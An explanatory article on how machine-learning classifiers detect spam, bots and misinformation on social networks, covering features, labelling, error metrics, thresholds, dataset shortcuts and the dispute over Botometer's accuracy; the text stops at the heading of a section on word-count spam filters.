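# Machine-learning detection of spam and misinformation on social networks, and its limits in crises

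## What do these detectors look for, and how do they decide?

Social networks such as Facebook, Instagram, X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit carry far more posts than any staff could read, so the companies use software to pick out spam, fake accounts and false stories. University researchers have also been building detectors for well over a decade, mostly with Twitter data. Nearly all of these detectors are classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to assign new items to categories. For example, given a few thousand posts that people have marked "spam" or "not spam", a classifier finds patterns that distinguish the two groups and uses them to label new posts.

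Those patterns come from old posts, so the method works to the extent that new posts resemble old ones. An earthquake, an epidemic or a war can make new posts look different within hours, because people suddenly write about different things and behave differently online. The harm this does depends partly on what the detector is for, and researchers use the terms for those purposes loosely.

### Spam, bots, misinformation and rumours

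Spam is unwanted content posted in bulk or deceptively, usually to sell, defraud or gain attention. Meta's *Spam* policy, which covers Facebook and Instagram, gives the example of a page owner who promises an iPhone to anyone who likes the page. X's policy on manipulation, *Authenticity* (2025), also prohibits bulk unsolicited replies, strings of unrelated hashtags and repeated posts of the same text. Accurate content can still be spam, such as an advertisement for a real shop that the owner pastes under five hundred strangers' posts.

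A bot is an account that software runs wholly or largely. Ferrara (2022), in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, points out that this definition concerns who controls the account and leaves intent aside. He thinks this is part of why researchers have put more work into finding bots than into finding spammers: to call something spam you often have to judge what the poster was after, whereas "does software run this account?" has an answer in principle. Plenty of bots are harmless. Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, studied 3,389 accounts that Reddit users had identified as bots and found moderators, utilities, anime reference services and a generator of Shakespearean dialogue. Reddit's own AutoModerator, which they mostly left out because it would have swamped the rest, has commented more than 600 million times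 since 2015. (Their sample leans towards the benign, as they say themselves, because covert bots tend to delete their accounts before enough users have voted on them. On Twitter, according to Ferrara, the vast majority of bots try to hide that they are automated.)

An account can be a bot without being a spammer, or the reverse. Meta's rule against posting at very high frequency applies to both people and scripts. X's *Developer Agreement* lets automated accounts repost for information or entertainment but bans automated likes.

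Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who posts it. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, a message on Twitter warned that the rain might contain harmful chemicals and that people should carry umbrellas. *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues, 2017) cites it as a false rumour with real consequences, since people were following such updates to stay safe. Most of those who passed it on may well have done so in good faith, once each, from ordinary accounts. In that case, a spam filter or bot detector would have had nothing to flag. The term "fake news" is usually narrower. *Rumor Detection on Social Media* (2019) notes that many researchers use it only for articles by news outlets that are intentionally and verifiably false.

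A rumour is a claim that circulates before anyone has verified it, and it may prove true. If a bystander correctly names a bombing suspect an hour before the police confirm it, the post is still a rumour for that hour. The rain warning, by contrast, was both a rumour and misinformation from the start, though at the time people could tell only that it was a rumour. Zubiaga and colleagues insist on this definition and fairly complain that some papers use "rumour" to mean a falsehood. *Automatic Rumor Detection on Microblogs* (2018) equates a rumour with verified fake information, while other authors use "rumour detection" for deciding whether a post is an unverified claim, and leave its truth to a second step. Two papers can therefore both report 90% on rumour detection but have tested different abilities. The confusion also matters in practice, since a platform that treats every unverified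 claim as false will suppress correct reports just when people most want them.

### One post's way through a detector

Suppose that an hour after an earthquake, an account posts "Police confirm bigger quake at 4 pm. Leave the city NOW, safe routes here" with a shortened link. The platform runs a classifier trained to find misinformation.

The system first collects what it can about the post: the text and link, the profile of the account, the replies and reposts so far. It then turns this material into features, meaning measurable properties that the classifier can take as input. Features come in three families:

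- Account metadata is data about the account other than what it posts, such as its age, follower count and posting rate.
- The wording of the post covers its vocabulary, punctuation, tone and links.
- Replies and sharing cover who responds, what they say, and how the post travels from account to account.

Detectors vary widely in how many features they use. Botometer, a well-known bot detector from Indiana University, computes more than a thousand for each account, according to its own description, which Ferrara reproduces.

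The detector then combines these features into a score. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, adds up a weight for each feature present and converts the total *z* into a number between 0 and 1: score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the sum starts at −3. An account less than two weeks old adds 1.5, more than a hundred posts a day adds 1.2, a shortened link adds 0.9, and a run of replies asking for a source adds 1.0. The total is 1.6 and the score is 0.83. More elaborate models use calculations that are much harder to interpret than this sum, but most still produce a score.

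A platform decides what to do with a post by setting one or more thresholds, which are scores above which the system takes a given action. In this example, the platform removes posts automatically above 0.95, sends those above 0.70 to a human reviewer and shows those above 0.50 to fewer people, so the earthquake post goes to a reviewer. Meta (2022) describes using one model to make the prediction and a separate system to choose whether to delete the content, demote it or pass it to a person. Facebook said in *How We Review Content* (2020) that it removed content automatically only when it was extremely likely to violate the rules, and that it had long used automation first for spam. X can also take milder steps, such as locking a suspicious account until the owner solves a puzzle or supplies a phone number, putting a warning on a link, or keeping a post out of search results and recommendations.

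Some rules in such a system do not come from training. X trains its abuse model on past violations, but it also uses heuristics, which are common patterns of behaviour or keywords, to react quickly to new kinds of violation. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it was using large language models to remove posts from the human review queue when they very probably broke no rule. By March 2026, according to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta was phasing in newer AI systems wherever they consistently outperformed its existing methods in tests, while people still made the most complex and consequential decisions.

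### Where the labels come from

In supervised learning, a program learns weights like those in the example from data already labelled with the right answers. Developers put most of the data in a training set, on which the program adjusts its weights until its scores fit the labels, and hold back the rest as a test set. Results on the test set estimate how well the classifier will do on new posts, though the estimate depends heavily on how the developers split the data. *Hunting for Spammers* (2015) found that studies of Twitter spam followed much the same workflow of collecting accounts, labelling a sample, choosing features, building the classifier and assessing it, but the labelling was disputed.

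Researchers call these labels "ground truth", though the term overstates their reliability. The most direct way to get them is to have people read the posts. For *POISED* (2017), a study of how spam spreads on Twitter, 14 security researchers labelled tweets independently, counting a tweet as spam if it pushed users to buy something, vote for someone or visit a link. Reading posts is slow, so many projects reuse judgements that others have already made.

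One source of labels is blocklists of dangerous sites. *PhishAri* (2013) looked for phishing, meaning links that trick people into giving up passwords. It checked 309,321 tweets against two public blocklists, used warnings shown by Twitter and a link-shortening service, and found 1,589 phishing tweets. It counted the rest as safe, including any phishing links these sources had not yet flagged. Another source is account suspensions. *ENWalk* (2017) revisited the profiles of 17 million Twitter users from 2009 and found that Twitter had suspended 100,758 of them. Three-quarters of the suspended accounts had posted at least one blocklisted link, which is decent support for treating them as spammers, but Twitter also suspended accounts for other reasons.

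Honeypots are a third method. Researchers set up 60 dummy Twitter accounts that did nothing a normal user would do, expecting that mostly spammers would approach them. They gathered 22,223 supposed spammers this way and compared them with 19,276 legitimate users. *Hunting for Spammers* points out that some innocent people also follow strangers in the hope of being followed back, so some of the supposed spammers may be legitimate. Reusing the data can introduce more errors. For *Making the Most of Tweet-Inherent Features for Social Spam Detection on Twitter* (2015), researchers needed labels for tweets but had only labels for users, so they picked one tweet at random from each account, which means a spammer's harmless tweet would have been labelled as spam.

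Platforms have a richer supply of training data. *How technology helps prioritize review* explains that each time one of Meta's reviewers rules on a post, they record which policy it broke, and that record is used for training.

Labels for misinformation are harder to get, because someone has to establish the facts. Fact-checking organisations such as Snopes and PolitiFact do this carefully but slowly, so datasets that rely on their verdicts often hold only a few hundred or a few thousand labelled items. *Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse* (2022) observes that fact-checkers pick claims that are popular or important, so the sample is also skewed. The main alternative is to rate publishers and label every article or link from an unreliable outlet "misinformation". This produces millions of labels, but many are wrong because unreliable outlets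 also print true stories. A classifier can then do well simply by learning to recognise the outlet. *Yesterday's News* (2024) reports that other datasets use crowdworkers (members of the public who label items, often for small payments) or apply the verdict on one claim to the whole article that contains it.

*A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) collected 75 misinformation datasets and examined 45 of them for quality. Most contained examples that were ambiguous or that nobody could have judged true or false from the information in the dataset. A classifier that agrees with such labels has matched the labellers' judgments, but it is hard to say whether it has done more than that.

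### Counting the errors

In this example, a classifier has scored each of 10,000 test posts, 200 of which are spam. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical. The first four rows of the table form a confusion matrix, which counts each type of correct and incorrect decision.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, flagged (true positives) | 160 | 100 |
| Spam, missed (false negatives) | 40 | 100 |
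| Legitimate, flagged (false positives) | 240 | 25 |
| Legitimate, left alone (true negatives) | 9,560 | 9,775 |
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 98.8% |
| Precision | 40% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.8% | 74.9% |

Accuracy, the share of all posts that the classifier sorted correctly, is close to useless here. A program that never flagged anything would be right about all 9,800 legitimate posts and score 98%, higher than the classifier at the lower threshold. This is why Google, in its teaching material on machine learning, advises against using accuracy whenever one class is rare.

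Precision is the share of flagged posts that are spam, which at the lower threshold is 160 out of 400. Recall is the share of all spam that the classifier flagged, 160 out of 200. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is closer to the lower of them. The widely used software library scikit-learn defines balanced accuracy (*balanced_accuracy_score*) as the average of the shares correctly classified in each class. At the lower threshold, the classifier gets 80% of the spam and 97.6% of the legitimate posts right, for a balanced accuracy of 88.8%. The do-nothing program would get 50%, because it classifies every legitimate post correctly but misses all the spam.

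For the same classifier on the same posts, F1 is better at the higher threshold and balanced accuracy is better at the lower one. The lower threshold produces 215 extra false alarms. These barely affect balanced accuracy because they are a small fraction of the 9,800 legitimate posts, but they lower F1 much more because they are over half of all flagged posts. Reporting only one of the two measures is therefore a choice about which errors matter, even if it is not deliberate.

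The last common measure, AUC, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random spam post above a random legitimate one. If two spam posts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three legitimate ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the spam post scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC is useful for comparing classifiers, but Google's *Classification* lesson recommends it only when the two classes are roughly the same size, and someone still has to choose a threshold even when the AUC is good.

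### Setting the threshold

The trade-off exists because some legitimate posts score higher than some spam, so lowering the threshold flags more of both. In the table, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 60 more spam posts but also flags 215 more legitimate ones. Only a classifier that separates the two groups better can reduce both missed spam and false alarms.

In January 2025 Meta publicly did the opposite, announcing that it would require more confidence before removing content. It estimated that in December 2024, when it was removing millions of items a day, one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, calling the change a trade-off in which the company would "catch less bad stuff" but take down fewer innocent people's posts. Meta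 reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March. The higher thresholds were only part of the cause, since Meta had also switched off some of its most error-prone systems. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that spam removals on Facebook fell from 730 million to 366 million over the same period. Meta's caution may not explain the whole drop, because the total also varies with what spammers do.

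Meta has since begun to publish its precision, which it estimates by having people relabel samples of the content it acted on. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. These figures combine many kinds of violation and include both human and automated decisions. For late 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) instead states that less than 0.1% of all content was wrongly removed. The two statements can both be true because the second divides the mistakes by all content posted, not just the content Meta acted on. Neither measure includes violating content that the filters missed.

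### Signs of falsehood

In the earthquake example, the detector relied on features that had tended to go with false posts in its training data: the account was new and busy, the link was short, and people were asking for a source. It didn't check whether the police had confirmed anything, so a real police press officer with a week-old account would have scored the same, and a false warning in calm prose from a ten-year-old account might have passed.

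Most classifiers in the field learn signs that go with falsehood or abuse and do not check the facts, although some newer systems have a large language model compare a claim with outside evidence. Meta gives the example of a false headline about public health, a screenshot of the same headline, and a near-identical image in which two changed words make the headline true. People see the difference easily, but software that matches new posts against known falsehoods can easily remove the true version along with the false one or, if it is tuned to require closer matches, let the screenshot through.

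Signs can be enough to classify a rumour when its subject stays the same. Zubiaga and colleagues give the example of the rumour that Barack Obama is a Muslim. People have argued about it for years in much the same words, so a classifier trained on the old arguments can still sort the new ones. A rumour about who carried out an attack this morning is harder to classify. Even if the classifier was trained on a dozen similar rumours, the names will almost certainly be new, and so will much of the vocabulary.

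## What can account metadata reveal?

Account metadata, such as an account's age, follower count and posting rate, is available even when a rumour involves new names and words. Detectors that use only this metadata work in any language. They could also check many more accounts, because Twitter used to attach a short record about the author to every tweet it supplied to researchers. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) report in *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection* that one access key allowed 8.6 million look-ups of these records a day, but only 43,200 accounts a day if the detector also needed recent tweets and mentions. However, whoever runs an account controls much of what its record contains.

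### Why each feature might help

Platforms suspend spammers, who then open new accounts, so a spammer's account is often young. Age is awkward to use, though, because it depends on when the researchers collected the data. Yang and colleagues found that including age made their classifier less accurate. They used it only to turn totals into rates, such as tweets or followers gained per day.

A high posting rate is suspicious because software can post continuously and spam is profitable only in bulk. However, newsrooms and enthusiasts also post a lot, and some fake accounts hardly post at all. Ferrara describes fake followers, which companies sell to people who want to look popular, as mostly just following the buyers.

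A low ratio of followers to accounts followed can be a sign of spam, because spammers often follow strangers in the hope that some will follow back, and most don't. New users often have a low ratio too.

Someone who runs a thousand accounts has little reason to fill in each profile, so detectors check whether a profile still has its default design and how long its description is. They also check whether the name looks random, since bulk registration sometimes produces random strings. Twitter handles can use 63 different characters, which makes 3,969 possible pairs of adjacent characters. Yang and colleagues counted how often each pair occurred in more than two million handles, then scored new handles by the geometric mean of their pairs' frequencies. A handle like "maria_lopez" scores high, while one like "xq7Zk0vJ" scores low.

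Verification was once the strongest sign that an account was genuine, because Twitter gave its blue tick to prominent people and organisations after checking who they were. Yang and colleagues added 1,987 verified accounts to their data as examples of humans, but set the "verified" feature to false for all of them. Otherwise, the classifier could have recognised these accounts by that feature alone, which would have made the test too easy.

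### How trees and forests combine the features

Most metadata detectors combine these features with decision trees. Here are eight invented accounts, four of which belong to spammers.

| Account | Age in days | Posts per day | Followers per account followed | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 | 0.05 | spammer |
| B | 20 | 40 | 0.02 | spammer |
| C | 35 | 120 | 0.9 | spammer |
| D | 400 | 150 | 0.1 | spammer |
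| E | 15 | 3 | 0.04 | person |
| F | 300 | 6 | 1.1 | person |
| G | 900 | 100 | 2.5 | person |
| H | 1,500 | 2 | 0.6 | person |

A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions. To choose the first question, the learning program tries every feature with every useful cut-off and measures how mixed the two resulting groups are. A common measure is Gini impurity, the chance that two accounts drawn at random from a group have different labels (putting the first back before drawing the second). For all eight accounts together, the Gini impurity is 0.5.

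Suppose the program first asks whether each account is younger than 60 days. A, B, C and E go in one group and the rest in the other. Each group has three accounts of one kind and one of the other, so both have an impurity of 0.375. Asking whether an account posts more than 23 times a day gives a lower average impurity. The busy group contains A, B, C, D and G and has an impurity of 0.32, while the quiet group contains only people and has an impurity of 0. The average, weighted by group size, is 5/8 × 0.32 = 0.20, the lowest of any question.

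The program then repeats the procedure inside each group. The quiet group needs no further question. In the busy group, the question "older than 650 days?" separates G from the four spammers. The finished tree classifies all eight accounts correctly with two questions.

However, the second question depends entirely on G, and the program would have learned a different rule from a slightly different sample. A random forest uses this instability by growing many trees, each on a random sample of the accounts in which some appear twice and others not at all. For each question in a tree, the program can choose from only a few randomly selected features. The trees then vote on how to classify an account.

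Suppose a forest of three trees classifies an unseen account that is 700 days old, posts 50 times a day and has a follower ratio of 0.3. The first tree is the one above, and it votes "person" because of the account's age. The second tree was trained without G, so it splits only on posting rate and votes "spammer". The third tree had to split on follower ratio first, then split on posting rate, and also votes "spammer". The score is the share of trees that vote "spammer", which is 2/3, or 0.67. This does not guarantee that 67% of accounts with this score are spammers.

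### From nineteen features to twenty thousand

REMS, the system presented in *Real-Time Spammers Detection Based on Metadata Features with Machine Learning* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2023), is close to the simplest that works. It calculates eleven ratios from eight items in the Twitter record, such as followers, likes and account age. The data came from 1.2 million users who had tweeted on any of 100 hashtags. The researchers watched these users for about a year, labelled the 211,000 accounts that disappeared as spammers, and labelled the rest genuine. These labels are rough, since people also delete their own accounts and some spammers' accounts remain.

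On a balanced set, half spammers and half genuine users, REMS reached an F1 of 0.74, with "genuine" as the positive class. A program that labeled every account genuine would score 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Ali and colleagues conclude that metadata alone is enough to identify spammers, but a gain of 0.07 over that baseline is weak support. No single feature had much effect on the results, as one would expect when eleven of the nineteen are calculated from the other eight.

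Botometer uses far more information. Davis, Varol and colleagues released its first version in May 2014 and described it in *BotOrNot* (2016). Yang, Ferrara and Menczer explain the fourth in *Botometer 101* (2022). This version fetched an account's 200 most recent tweets, along with tweets that mentioned the account, and computed features from the profile, the account's contacts, the timing of its posts, and their language and sentiment. It used several random forests instead of one, with one for each type of bot in the training data and one for humans, and combined their results.

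Its developers tested it by cross-validation, training on four-fifths of the labelled accounts, testing on the remaining fifth, and rotating which fifth was held out. The AUC was 0.99. They cautioned that this result held for accounts resembling the training data, and that accuracy might fall for other languages, other settings and new kinds of bot. An account's score depended on its recent tweets, so it drifted from week to week.

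The Indiana team also built BotometerLite, a fast version that used only 20 metadata features. While developing it, they trained random forests on one public dataset and tested them on another. The AUC was sometimes below 0.5, worse than guessing, which means that traits that indicated a bot in one dataset indicated a human in the other. So they tried every combination of eight candidate datasets for training, and the best classifier used only five of them, outperforming the one trained on all eight.

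Attackers can edit their own metadata, which was a problem for Facebook. Its teams used to pick features such as an account's age, location and number of friends, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook's DEC AI framework took down hundreds of millions of fake accounts* (2019). *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that also summarises the properties and behaviour of the account's friends, and of accounts further away, to compute more than 20,000 features per account. A spammer can control how many friend requests he sends, but not how many all of his friends send. He could try to blend in by befriending many real people, but most would reject his requests, and those rejections are easy to detect.

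Training a model on so many features would normally require a very large number of hand-labelled accounts. Facebook reduced this need by training in two stages. Engineers first trained a neural network on a large set of accounts that simple rules had flagged, knowing that some of those labels were wrong. They used the values from the network's next-to-last layer as a compact summary of each account. They then used the summaries of a much smaller set of accounts, which people had reviewed, to train gradient-boosted trees, which are decision trees grown one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The system produces a separate score for each kind of abuse.

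Xu and colleagues estimate that the system cut the number of abusive accounts on Facebook by 27% beyond what other methods had caught, and they saw no sign that attackers had adapted to it. Outsiders cannot check this estimate, which comes from the company itself. Still, it measures an effect on a live network over more than two years, which no evaluation of an academic detector can do. It also covers only the hard cases, the accounts that other methods had missed. According to the slides for the paper, Facebook took down 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration, and about 5% of its monthly active users were still abusive accounts.

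### One question, 98% accuracy

By the early 2020s, academic researchers were reporting near-perfect bot detection on most public datasets. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) investigated whether this was because bots were easy to recognise or because the datasets were easy to classify. They trained a decision tree on each of eleven widely used Twitter datasets, limiting each tree to four successive questions and to the kinds of feature used by the best published model for that dataset.

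The dataset cresci-2017 contains 10,894 bots and 3,474 humans. The best published model, a neural network that used the text of the tweets, was essentially perfect on it. A decision tree with one rule, which labeled an account human if it had tweeted the word "earthquake" and a bot otherwise, reached an accuracy of 0.98.

Hays and colleagues looked up several of the human accounts and found that each had tweeted the word "earthquake" and an automated account had then replied to ask for details. The dataset's creators later confirmed that they had taken the human accounts from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter. A classifier trained on this data could learn to label any account that mentions an earthquake as human, and so miss bots that post about one after it happens.

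Most of the other datasets had similar shortcuts. On twibot-2020, checking only whether an account was verified gave an accuracy of 0.82, five points below the best model. The dataset's creators had started from well-known verified users and worked outwards through the people they followed. They had also automatically labelled every verified account human, but discarded other accounts when crowdworkers disagreed too much. On caverlee-2011, which researchers collected with honeypots, a decision tree with two levels of questions reached 0.91, partly by using the account's creation date. Few of the spam accounts were more than a month old when collection began, probably because Twitter suspended spammers quickly. The trees did badly on a few datasets. On rtbust-2019, a tree scored 0.71, 22 points below the best model, but that model used the time between retweets, which the creators had also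 used to find the bots.

If a simple rule works because bots are simple, it should carry over from one dataset to another. To check this, Hays and colleagues trained random forests of 100 trees on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. Every forest used the same few counts, such as followers and tweets. Here are the balanced accuracies, for which guessing gives 0.50.

| Dataset left out | Accounts from the training datasets | Accounts from the dataset left out |
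|---|---|---|
| twibot-2020 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| feedback-2019 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| rtbust-2019 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| midterm-2018 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| stock-2018 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| cresci-2017 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| gilani-2017 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| cresci-2015 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| yang-2013 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| caverlee-2011 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

The datasets cresci-2017, cresci-2015 and midterm-2018 are exceptions. Hays and colleagues' explanation is that such datasets share accounts with others or that researchers collected and labelled them in similar ways. This is convincing for the two cresci datasets, since both contain the same collection of fake followers. It is less convincing for midterm-2018, which came from the Indiana group rather than the Italian group that produced the other two. Its bots may just be easy to identify, since a single question is enough to classify 97% of that dataset correctly.

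Hays and colleagues doubt that collecting more datasets would solve the problem. They trained decision trees to predict which of seven datasets a spam account came from, and the trees reached a balanced accuracy of 0.75, compared with less than 0.15 for guessing. Even spam accounts supposedly of the same type differ depending on who collected the data.

The finding has not changed everyone's habits. *Exploring social bots* (2024) reports 99.4% accuracy on cresci-2017, using a random forest with eight features.

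Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), who include creators of cresci-2017 and developers of Botometer, defend the field in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. They object that a detector should never use a feature, such as verification, that also helped to select or label the data, and that it is unfair to compare a tree fitted to one dataset with a general-purpose detector. The first objection is right as a rule for building detectors, but Hays and colleagues say explicitly that they don't propose their trees as detectors. They use the trees to expose the leak, which a more complex model trained on the same data can exploit without anyone noticing.

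Cresci and colleagues make two other points that are stronger. First, Hays and colleagues tested only classifiers that learn from labels and judge accounts one at a time, so their results provide little evidence about methods that look for coordinated groups of accounts. Second, nobody could assemble a truly representative set of bots, because the accounts in a network share quirks left by whoever runs it, and nobody knows how many networks remain hidden. The second point is a good defence of the people who collected the data, but it is no reason to trust the accuracy figures.

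### Bots of an unfamiliar kind

An earlier experiment, *LOBO* (Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2018), measured how a detector performs on a new network of bots. The researchers gathered more than 1.5 million bots of some 20 types, including accounts that tweeted only quotations from Star Wars novels, and about a million presumed humans. Their best classifier, which used 30 features of accounts and their tweets, was almost 98% accurate.

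Then they ran their LOBO ("leave one botnet out") test. They took equal numbers of each type of bot, removed one type from the training data and counted how many bots of that type the classifier could still find. On average it found 57.5%, but the results varied widely. The classifier caught 98% of one network, but only 2% of a group that spammed job offers and 0.7% of a group of "social spambots", which imitate ordinary users.

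A few examples were often enough to fix the problem. With eight of those social spambots in the training data, the classifier found 72% of the others, and with 32 it found 95%. But for bots that researchers had caught with honeypots, 256 examples raised the figure only from 80% to 84%. Echeverría and colleagues found that these accounts look much like real users, so extra examples helped little.

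### The quarrel over Botometer

Detectors can also mistake people for bots, and the angriest argument in the field is over Botometer doing so. Hundreds of studies relied on the tool, and Elon Musk cited it in his legal fight with Twitter in 2022. Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour* describes how one of the tool's creators then gave a series of interviews to explain why Musk's figures were meaningless.

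In April 2018, Gallwitz and Kreil ran Botometer on the members of the US Congress who used Twitter. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it labelled 47% of them bots. When they repeated the test in May 2019, it labelled only 0.4% bots. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, suspect that the developers had meanwhile added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. If so, the improvement on Congress is not evidence that Botometer became more accurate on other accounts. In other tests in May 2019, Botometer flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa as bots. It also classified as human 61% of the self-declared bots in one public collection.

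Cresci and colleagues reply that staff usually run politicians' accounts with dedicated software, and that many detectors count partly automated accounts as bots by definition. They add that a few hundred celebrities are not a fair sample of Twitter. The sampling point is sound, but the software point is hard to reconcile with the second test, because if the software made these accounts bots in 2018, Botometer was wrong about nearly all of them in 2019.

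Gallwitz and Kreil also examined accounts that Botometer had flagged as bots in ordinary research. An earlier study had reported that the share of bots among the followers of German political parties rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. Using the same threshold in 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil got 51.8%. They checked 109 of the flagged accounts by hand and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, including a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account. For a second study, on tweets about vaccines, they checked 121 flagged accounts and judged 116 to be people or organisations with no sign of automation; the other five were harmless bots.

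The developers had already responded to earlier critics of this kind in *Botometer 101*, where Yang and colleagues accuse some of them of picking small groups of accounts with many errors to discredit the whole field. Cresci and colleagues say that Gallwitz and Kreil used a different version of the tool and a different set of followers from the German study, inspected only 0.04% of those followers, and counted suspended accounts and accounts that automatically post news headlines as human.

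Some of this criticism is valid. The jump to 51.8% may well come from the change of version, and the definition of a bot did shift to suit the argument. But someone who tweeted once to ask for help is not a bot under any definition. Other researchers who did not set out to criticise anyone found the same pattern. One team studying the debate about masks checked 500 accounts by hand and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tracked the scores of 4,134 accounts of known type for three months. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, they found that the scores were imprecise, particularly in German, and varied enough over time to move accounts across even a cautious threshold.

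Gallwitz and Kreil go too far in the other direction by putting their best guess for the number of bots following the German parties at zero. Finding no bots among 109 accounts is compatible with up to about 3% of the 270,572 accounts they had flagged being bots. They also didn't check any accounts that Botometer had classified as human. They provide strong evidence that a high Botometer score was a poor reason to call a particular account a bot, but only weak evidence about how many bots there were.

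Bot counts also depend on the threshold. Botometer's developers showed this by comparing tweets about two cryptocurrencies with tweets about Apple shares. At a threshold of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets, but at 0.7 they posted a larger share of the Apple tweets. The developers advise researchers to label some accounts from their own data by hand and use them to choose the threshold. *Social Bots* (2023) recommends training a new classifier on such a sample, while acknowledging that many projects lack the resources to do so.

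### What has changed since

Almost all of this work describes Twitter as it was before the blue tick changed meaning. In November 2022, the company began selling the tick by subscription, and in April 2023 it started removing the ticks it had given out free. A classifier that learned from twibot-2020 to treat a tick as proof of a human would now misclassify spammers who buy one. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the paid tick misled users about which accounts were genuine.

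The same decision faulted X for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In 2023, the company had ended the free access that academic detectors depended on, and Botometer stopped scoring live accounts. Researchers therefore often have to test detectors on old datasets. Cresci and colleagues point out that the accounts in a dataset are usually a few years older than its publication date. The pan-2019 collection, for example, consists largely of material that others had published between 2011 and 2017.

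Bots' writing has improved. In 2022, Ferrara was already describing bots that wrote their posts with language models such as GPT-2, which is primitive by the standards of 2026. Well-written posts can't fool a detector that reads only metadata, but a language model can just as easily generate a thousand plausible names and biographies, so a complete profile is probably now a much weaker sign of a human owner. Account age is also unreliable, because criminals sell hijacked accounts that real people opened years ago and abandoned. The behaviour of an account's friends is harder to fake, but only the platforms can see enough of it to build a detector like Facebook's.

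## What can the wording of a post reveal?

Detectors that read a post's text need no other data from the platform, and they can find signs of spam even when the account's metadata looks innocent. For example, a spammer who buys a ten-year-old account still has to write the advertisement. Text is less useful for detecting false claims, because a false sentence can look the same as a true one.

### Turning text into numbers

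The simplest way to turn text into numbers is to count words. Developers choose a vocabulary of, say, 8,000 words, and each post becomes a list of 8,000 counts, nearly all of them zero. Researchers call this a bag of words because it discards word order, so "The bridge is closed, not the tunnel" and "The tunnel is closed, not the bridge" produce identical lists. But the method is fast, needs only a few thousand labelled posts, and lets anyone look up the weight a simple classifier gives each word.

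Plain word counts give too much weight to common words like "the". TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects for this by multiplying a word's count in a post by ln(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of posts in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. If 9,000 of 10,000 posts contain "the" and 49 contain "mask", a post that uses "the" twice and "mask" once gets 2 × 0.105 = 0.21 for "the" and 5.3 for "mask". The formula also gives high weights to misspellings, which are rare but not informative, and it treats "mask" and "respirator" as no more alike than "mask" and "Tuesday".

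Word embeddings help a classifier handle words that were missing from its training examples. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, often between 25 and 200. A program learns these numbers from large amounts of unlabelled text by tracking which words occur near each other. "Mask" and "respirator" occur in similar surroundings and get similar lists, so a classifier trained on examples containing only one of them can often handle the other. But people can't interpret the individual numbers, and each word has only one list, so "mask" gets the same numbers whether it means a surgical mask or a Halloween mask.

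BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, represents the same word with different numbers in different sentences. It is a transformer, a type of neural network that repeatedly updates the numbers for each word using those for the other words in the passage. Google hid words in ordinary text and trained BERT to predict them from the words on both sides. To build a detector, developers usually fine-tune BERT by adding a small classifying layer and continuing the training on labelled posts. A fine-tuned BERT can tell the bridge from the tunnel, but it is slower and harder to inspect, and it reads at most 512 words or pieces of words at once. It can also learn any pattern that separates the two groups of training posts, including accidental ones.

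BERT is sometimes only slightly more accurate than a simple word-count model. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, tested both on FakeNewsNet, a widely used collection of news articles. Logistic regression on the words of the headlines was about 78% accurate, while BERT, which also had the articles, reached 81%. On a collection of Reddit posts, word counts slightly beat the published BERT result. Zhou and colleagues recommend always trying a word-count model first. If it nearly matches the best system and relies on odd words, the dataset probably contains superficial clues to the correct labels.

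Detectors can also use a post's images and video. One network converts a picture into a list of numbers, other software extracts any words in it or transcribes a video's soundtrack, and the detector combines the results with the post's text. This helps with memes and screenshots whose captions contain little information. It helps much less when someone posts a genuine photograph of an old flood as if it were current, because neither the picture nor the caption looks wrong on its own.

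### A spam filter built from word counts

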